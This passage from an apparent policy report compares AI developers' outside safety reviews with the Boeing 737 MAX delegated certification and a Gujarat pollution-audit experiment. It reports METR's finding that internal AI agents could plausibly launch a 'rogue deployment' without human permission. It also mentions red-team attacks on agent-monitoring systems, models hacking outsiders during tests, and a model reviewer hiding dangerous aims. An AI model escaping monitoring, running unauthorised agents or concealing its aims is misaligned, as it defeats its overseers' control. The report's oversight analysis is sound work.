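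### Credit for disclosure

Five of the six errors are Anthropic's, but that would be a poor reason to trust it less than its rivals. If two companies each made ten such errors and one disclosed five while the other disclosed none, a count of known errors would rank the more open company last. The public knows about the filter gap because Anthropic described it, including, in a footnote, how an attacker could have been hired. It knows about the private estimate of acceleration because Anthropic let METR read the confidential report and publish its disagreement with the public one.

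The credit is limited because an outside tip uncovered the contractors' use of Mythos Preview, METR's questions prompted the correction about training, and Anthropic decided which evidence of acceleration the public could see. But a company would soon stop disclosing problems if it or its customers punished every disclosure. It makes more sense to hold an error against a company when it hid the problem, or when the problem returns after the company said it had dealt with it. The pressure on models' reasoning is the closest thing to a repeated failure on Anthropic's record.

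Anthropic says it published its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones. Any company that hires contractors to rate its models' answers could check whether its filters run on the contractors' conversations, but so far none has published the result.

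## When the regulator relies on the manufacturer: the Boeing 737 MAX

No regulator had checked that Anthropic's filters were running or that OpenAI's test environment would hold. In the United States, by contrast, a new aircraft model can't enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves it. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, a system known as delegated certification. Boeing's staff handled most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

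The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, so the report's facts are harder to dismiss than its judgments about blame.

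### Who does the checking

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Under the current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a unit inside the company. At the time of the MAX, the members of Boeing's unit, called "authorized representatives", checked data from Boeing's ordinary engineers against FAA rules. They did this on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing employed and paid them.

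The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood or low-risk items and to handle safety-critical and novel designs itself. It reviews the delegated work according to risk and issues the final approval of the design. For the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives that same month. Of those who replied, 39 percent had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. Its December 2015 settlement with Boeing had required the two most senior people in the unit to stop advocating for the company. The FAA was also poorly placed to notice problems. The Transportation Department's inspector general had reported in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of delegated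 work often found paperwork errors instead of serious safety issues.

### The flight-control software

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If the nose rose too far relative to the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

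Regulators grade each possible failure by its effects, and the grade determines how rare the failure has to be. A "major" failure, which reduces safety margins or makes the crew's job harder, may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure is once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, reported in September 2019 that Boeing had graded a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major".

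That grade depended on the assumption that the pilots would recover. If a fault triggered MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, the most the grade allows, and one crew in 100 failed to respond in time, there would be one crash per 10 million hours, 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Because safety depended on the pilots' response, the assumption needed the same evidence as any other safeguard.

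The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. An authorized representative asked in 2015 whether this made MCAS vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with that design anyway.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time at low speed, instead of 0.6. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the House committee that he hadn't known MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers.

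FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. They also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, but on the first flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

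Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million, and Southwest had ordered 200. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The staff decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed.

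| Date | What people at Boeing knew | What the FAA heard |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond | Boeing found no record of telling the FAA, and at least four authorized representatives knew |
| March 2016 | MCAS could now move the stabilizer further | The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, hours after the redesign, learned of it only after the first crash |
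| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorized representative worried about faulty sensor data | Nothing from that representative, whose colleagues had discounted the concern |
| August 2017 | An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAXs | Nothing until after the first crash |

Boeing said it had not been required to share the test pilot's result. After the first crash, an FAA office reviewed Boeing's submissions on MCAS and found no breach of the rules. In most of these cases, the authorized representatives had also done their job, which was to confirm compliance, and no rule required them to report every doubt. As a result, the submissions complied with FAA regulations but left out the facts the agency most needed.

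### The decision to keep flying

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor set off MCAS. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to stop a runaway stabilizer. Pilots were unfamiliar with the name MCAS because Boeing had asked the FAA to take it out of the manual, and FAA staff deleted it from the draft directive because they thought an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency.

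In December the FAA estimated the remaining risk, counting the directive as a safeguard and assuming that Boeing would eventually build 4,800 MAXs. It predicted that, without a change to the software, the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. An FAA review board considered the estimate on 11 December. Boeing was expected to have a fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

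The figure of 15 accidents assumes decades of flying with the software unchanged, so it can make the FAA's decision look worse than it was. The FAA was deciding only about the months until July, when the software was due to be fixed. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew that long, 15.4 accidents would mean one for every 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 MAXs flying for seven months would total 233 aircraft-years, so the chance of another fatal crash before the fix was about 1 in 40. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45 years, which would lower the chance to about 1 in 60.

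An official could reasonably have accepted that risk if the estimate was sound. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the estimate assumed 99 crews out of 100 would react correctly within 10 seconds, and the result depended heavily on that assumption. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the chance of a crash before July would be about 1 in 4. The test pilot who took longer than 10 seconds would have been an obvious reason to doubt the assumption, but Boeing had not told the FAA about that test.

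The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, who recovered after a third pilot riding in the cockpit told them which switches to use. Neither crew recovered without help. Two cases are a tiny sample, but they fit badly with a 99 percent success rate.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another faulty sensor had set off MCAS. By the FAA's estimate, the chance of a crash in the three months since the review board met had been about 1 in 100. The crash could have been very bad luck, but it is more likely that the estimate was far too low. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

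The FAA's main reason for not grounding the MAX earlier was that pilots could handle the fault. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. In February 2019, he and other FAA officials had described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off" to the committee's leaders. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after both crashes, told a hearing in December 2019 that the agency hadn't really known the root cause. He later acknowledged in writing that the agency had known after the first crash that a faulty sensor set off MCAS.

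Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, asked why the FAA hadn't grounded the fleet once it had the estimate. He said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. The FAA would not tell him which of its leaders had known about the analysis, and Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details. So it is unclear whether anyone senior enough to ground the fleet weighed the 1 in 40 risk and accepted it. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the crashes, which exposed more people to the risk. Passengers on those planes could not have known about the estimate, which the committee published only in December 2019.

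### The 2020 law and what has changed since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It addressed several of the gaps directly:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the approval of that feature.
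- The FAA approves the individual members of a manufacturer's delegated unit, whom the company had previously chosen with much less involvement from the agency.
- Managers at the manufacturer may not interfere with those members' work, and the law protects employees who report safety problems.

The law also set up an expert panel, which reported on Boeing's delegated unit in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect its members, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through decisions about pay. The company's control over pay makes a rule against interference hard to enforce.

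In November 2019 the FAA had also taken back from Boeing the final inspection and certification of each new MAX. It did the same for the Boeing 787 in 2022 because of production defects. In August 2023 its officials tried to return both tasks to Boeing. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* reports that the inspector general found no objective criteria behind this attempt. Problems in 737 inspections had been increasing, and the case for returning the 787 task was based on three inspections.

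In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which stopped the plan. FAA inspectors were signing off every new MAX then, so the agency's own final check had missed the defect, which shows that taking a task back from the manufacturer does not guarantee an effective check.

The FAA had better evidence for the next attempt. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. Over eight months they found similar numbers and kinds of production problems, according to the FAA (2026). Boeing has issued all the certificates for both models since 20 July 2026. The FAA still inspects and audits Boeing's production lines, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's wider delegated authority for three years.

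Alternating weeks is a good way to test a delegate, because both sides inspect aircraft from the same factories and the regulator can compare the results. Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, which may have made them more careful than they will be later. The comparison also covers only whether finished aircraft match their approved design. It would not have caught the problem with MCAS, which was part of that design. Boeing cannot approve the designs of the two newest MAX versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by itself.

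### The case for delegation

The FAA could not do all the certification work alone. According to View from the Wing, it has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft far better than any newcomer could. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons. If the FAA did everything itself, its engineers would have less time for the few items that could bring down an aircraft.

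Defenders can also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. That is strong evidence that the whole system works, including pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, but weaker evidence about delegated approval of new designs, because most of those flights used models that had been in service for years. It also leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines flying an aircraft that the FAA had approved. When the MAX was grounded, its rate was roughly two fatal crashes per million flights, compared with one per 10 million for the previous 737, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

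More FAA staff might not have prevented the MAX crashes either. The committee's staff listed for Bahrami what the FAA had learned after the first crash, including the single sensor and the missing risk assessment, and he said that it had raised no serious red flags for him. The agency shared Boeing's belief that pilots would cope. In other cases its managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, such as over lightning protection on the 787. Delegation is probably unavoidable for products this complex. It went wrong on the MAX because Boeing controlled which facts reached the FAA, and the FAA didn't test the assumption it had most reason to doubt.

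### What to ask before relying on a developer's checks

A regulator can put these questions to a manufacturer, and most of them also suit outside reviewers of AI companies:

- **Which results did you leave out because no rule required them?** A developer can answer a request for "required documents" honestly and still withhold a test like Boeing's. Ask it to sign a statement that it has disclosed every result that counts against its conclusion.
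- **What has changed since you assessed the risk?** Compare the date of each analysis with the date of the last design change. For an AI model, include changes to its tools, permissions and filters.
- **Which safeguards depend on a person reacting in time?** Ask for measured reaction times from people who weren't expecting the failure. An alarm on an AI agent protects nobody if staff take days to act on it.
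- **What single fault would defeat the protection?** If the answer is one sensor, one setting or one monitor, ask why there is no second one.
- **Who pays the checkers, and can they come to us without permission?** Interview some of them without their managers, and ask what they raised inside the company that went nowhere.
- **Can the person who signs explain how the system fails?** A chief engineer who approves a change without knowing these things has added a signature but no check.
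- **Which checks did we hand over after the work began, and why?** Take back at least one of the most dangerous items and repeat the check from the original data.

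## Getting an outside review the developer does not control

Boeing chose, employed and paid the people who did most of the checking on the 737 MAX. An AI company that brings in an outside reviewer does not employ that reviewer, but it may still choose them, pay for the work, decide which documents to hand over, and remove passages before the findings are published. Any of these powers can weaken a review. Economists have tested in a real market what happens when the inspected company can no longer choose and pay its inspector.

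### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

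Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
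- Every auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

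To see how auditors behaved under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that still used it. The auditors reported 7 percent of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

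Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction came from cleaner wastewater at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Part of the gap comes from a few very high readings at plants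 under the old system, and capping them lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The pay for accuracy probably helped, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when that pay began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with spot checks. Without spot checks, better-paid auditors could still take bribes.

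AI differs from this market because nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way a college can remeasure a chimney. No one can therefore pay a reviewer for getting the headline rating right. Many smaller claims in a Risk Report are easier to check, such as whether a filter was running or how many people answered a survey. Several of the known errors at Anthropic were in claims like these.

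In a hypothetical report with 50 such claims, three of them false, a reviewer who checks ten at random has about a 50 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. If the developer publishes four such reports and each is checked this way, the chance that no false claim is found is about 6 percent. Spot checks of a fifth of the claims would therefore give a developer that publishes regularly a strong reason to check its own facts first.

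Gujarat also had 34 to 42 audit firms working in the sample each year, whereas very few organisations can review a frontier AI developer. Even with only three qualified reviewers, choosing one by lot would stop a developer from picking the friendliest. An equivalent of Gujarat's regulator would be harder to find. It had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, and the plants reduced their pollution because an honest report could lead to penalties.

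### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic has set rules for most of these choices in its policy. It concedes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews, and calls its approach an experiment.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. The trust's approval is a real check because management doesn't appoint the trustees, but the trust can only accept or refuse the candidates Anthropic puts forward. Anthropic could come closer to the Gujarat system by letting the trust draw up the list.

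The rule about money is looser. It excludes reviewers only if their income and standing rest "entirely" on work for Anthropic and other AI developers. Read literally, this would admit a firm that earned 80 percent of its income from AI developers. The rules also don't cover a reviewer's donors, which matters for METR because it depends on donations. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can survive without any one donor more easily than a small charity could. It still needs the companies to give it access.

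In a full review, the reviewers together see the whole Risk Report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, but doesn't promise interviews or raw data. METR received more than this in the 2025 pilot, including written answers, interviews with key employees and a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, in addition to the unredacted report (METR, 2025). The extra access was essential, because follow-up questions revealed the error about training pressure on the model's reasoning.

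Anthropic may also divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise. This makes sense for biology and computer security, but a specialist who reads only one section can't notice that a safeguard the section relies on is missing from another. At least one reviewer should have the job of following each safeguard through the whole report.

Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report and any release that depends on it. An outside review can therefore prompt a correction or change the next decision, but it comes too late to affect that approval. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust see a report, and may require this later.

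The August 2026 reviews took much longer than 30 days. METR published its review of the misalignment section 67 days after the Risk Report and its review of the automated research section 83 days after it. In the meantime, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A month is long enough to check the logic of a written argument but not to collect much new evidence, which METR's 11 weeks of work on research speed depended on. Reviewers could meet a short deadline if they started while the company was still drafting its report.

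Reviewers also have to assess the redactions without revealing the redacted text. They state whether they agree with Anthropic's reasons for the redactions, and whether any redacted passage bears on a disagreement they have with the report. Anthropic (2025) first tried this in the pilot, with METR and its own stress-testing team. It is a good rule because readers learn whether something important is missing. But Anthropic decides what to redact, and the reviewers can only object to its decisions.

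Apart from confidential details, reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review. METR has used this freedom well. After Anthropic revised its February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and explained the differences, and it did the same for the automated research section in May. Readers can see how METR's judgment changed when Anthropic changed its text, which a single final review would not show.

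#### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so management alone can't block that finding. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

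This lets the developer decide when a review is required. In August Anthropic estimated that its research speed-up was just under the threshold, so its own rules did not require the reviews that METR later wrote. Even its November announcement was about models it expected to build, so it could still argue that none of its current models is highly capable, although using that argument to avoid a review would be hard to defend.

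The trust can close this gap by requiring a review of any report, or any part of one, at any time. It had not used this power when the August report came out. thezvi urged the trustees to use it next time, at a minimum, and The Next Web put an outside review first among the things that would settle its doubts about the report. METR's two reviews followed in October and November, but its list of publications doesn't attribute either to a request from the trust. The trust may also ask for a private review, so outsiders might never hear that it had used its power. Each Risk Report could easily tell them by stating whether the trust had requested a review.

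About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check doesn't cover whether Anthropic's judgments about risk were right. A company could pass it by sending every document to the correct people on time, which Boeing largely did.

### METR's four-company pilot

In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR examined how each company used AI internally, rather than testing one model before its release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

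METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish. METR wrote the public report itself, and the companies had no right to approve it. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made one highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop it. METR expected their ability to do so to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

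METR was frank about what it had given up in return for access:

- Any company could have left without the public knowing, at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a cut only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
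- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The option to withdraw silently is the most damaging of these terms. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing it had taken part. If any did, the published results leave out the less favorable reports, just as unpublished trials make a drug look better than it is. METR could mostly fix this by announcing the participants at the start.

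### Is METR independent enough?

The main criticism of METR is that it can't work without the companies' cooperation. One reader commented on its pilot report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR partly agrees, saying that the need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and smaller judgments, such as which redactions to contest. It stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

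METR's published record is partial evidence of its independence. It said publicly that Anthropic's case on automated research didn't support its conclusion, and later that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A reviewer anxious to please would have softened both findings. But METR has so far agreed with every overall risk rating it has reviewed. It has shown that it will criticise a company's reasoning, but not yet that it would publish a verdict of "unacceptable" and risk losing access to that company.

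Developers have the opposite worry, that reviewers may be hostile or careless with secrets. Ryan Greenblatt had publicly called for an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in before METR contracted him to help read OpenAI's logs, and METR later hired him. A known critic is unlikely to be lenient, and the company can reply in public if he is unfair. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Security is a stronger reason than hostility for companies to limit what leaves their buildings, and bringing reviewers inside is one way to manage that risk.

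METR has started to do this. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and one person each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and internal systems. Reviewers on site can check claims as the company makes them, which also solves the problem of reviews arriving after the decision.

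Working alongside the developer for months can make a reviewer less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Gujarat limited auditors to three years per plant to address this problem, and an embedded reviewer would need a much shorter limit. METR could also send staff who have never worked with the company to repeat a sample of the checks.

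### Review by one of Anthropic's own models

Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the August Risk Report and made criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair. According to The Next Web, the model began by disclosing its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models".

A model can read internal messages, documents and code far faster than a person can, so a company could run such a review on every draft. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, trained it, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish the result. The report was also partly about whether Mythos 5 itself could be trusted. If the model had been hiding dangerous aims, it could have hidden them in its review too.

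| Arrangement | Who chose the reviewer | Who paid | What the reviewer saw | Who controlled the published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, on three visits a year | The auditor, who wanted the plant's business again |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The same | The auditor, subject to spot checks |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Not specified | The full Risk Report, apart from legal redactions | The reviewer, apart from confidential details |
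| METR's pilot | METR and each company by agreement | METR's donors | Internal models and confidential information | METR, after each company had cleared its own information |
| Review by Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal messages, documents and code | Anthropic |

A model is best used as a search tool for human reviewers, who could give it their own questions and check the original documents it points to. They could also test it by planting a few false statements in a draft and counting how many it catches. Using a rival developer's model would remove part of the conflict of interest, but few companies would let a competitor's system read their internal messages.

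### Employees who talk to reviewers

Reviewers get much of their information from the developer's staff, so a review also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on it.

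OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and gave few details.

The investigation began after a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, describes what followed. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages on the app Signal to disappear. Balesni said the investigators suspected Greenblatt was the source. Greenblatt denies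 passing on confidential information. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers believe that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says that OpenAI had authorised the contact and that he had removed company secrets first.

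Wang heard a different reason, which was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts on the public evidence. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for the source of a leak, and disappearing messages make such a search harder. The researchers have an interest in defending themselves, but their accounts are specific, and OpenAI hasn't answered them in similar detail. All three say OpenAI never explained in writing what sensitive information they had mishandled. If a company dismisses the person it assigned to talk to its reviewers, it should be able to show which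 rule that person broke.

Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals probably make its future reviews less reliable. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. Employees who don't know which conversations could end their careers will say less to reviewers, who can't tell when an answer is incomplete.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a reason to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened so far. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised on 12 September to widen access for outside evaluators, and that the company repeated its commitment after the dismissals. On 22 October METR published the results of its test of OpenAI's monitoring, though OpenAI redacted some findings. But much of that work may have been under way before the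 dismissals, so its publication is weak evidence that OpenAI will grant the next request for access.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Anthropic's October agreement with METR comes close to this. Under the agreement, employees should share information with METR except in listed categories, one of which is model architectures, the internal designs of the models. Anthropic considers these especially likely to leak. But a new architecture could also make a model's reasoning unreadable, the danger the three OpenAI researchers had been warning about. A company could protect the design and still tell reviewers whether a planned model will write down less of its reasoning than the current one.

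### What the law requires

A developer that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk, in addition to running its own tests. The developer can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

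The European rule is weaker than it looks. The developer chooses the evaluators, and their reports go to the AI Office with no general duty to publish them. The evaluators test the model, whereas METR also examines the developer's argument. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. The AI Act still requires them to evaluate their models, but it doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators.

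The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the closest of the legal arrangements here to Gujarat's new system, because the developer doesn't choose the reviewer. The value of this power depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and the will to use it more than occasionally.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose their use of outside review but does not require them to get one. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when they release a new frontier model, they must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required an annual independent audit, but the governor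 vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Private reviewers such as METR are not on that list, so this part of the law would give little help to an employee in Korbak's position, even if everything he told METR was true.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and it doesn't require developers to commission an outside review.

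In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The government has tested some models since 2024, but under voluntary agreements. In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

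Developers have no legal duty to do this, so members of Congress have had to ask. Casar (2026), a congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic on 2 September about three incidents in which its models had hacked outsiders during tests. He asked the company to commit to publishing METR's findings in full by a set date. He also complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs, so nobody outside could check its claim that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incidents. The letter doesn't compel Anthropic to answer.

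Some people want governments to license private verifiers instead of building large agencies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete with one another. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that stalled in the legislature, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier developers. Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough.

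Competition among verifiers could attract more talent than government pay scales allow. It could also reward the most lenient verifier, especially if a certificate protects the buyer from lawsuits. Gujarat could already revoke auditors' licences for false reports, but under the old system auditors still falsely reported 29 percent of their readings as within the limit. A licensing scheme for AI would need the other parts of the Gujarat reform. The regulator could charge developers a levy, assign the verifiers itself, and send a second team to repeat some of their checks.

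## Making, recording and reopening the decision

An outside review can correct a developer's estimate, but someone still has to decide whether to approve the release. The estimate, whether a figure or a rating, may contain errors that neither the developer nor the reviewers have noticed, and the decision-maker needs to allow for these before comparing it with the limit.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

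A risk estimate is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for a hidden flaw by adding two parts:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose its argument looks solid, so the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

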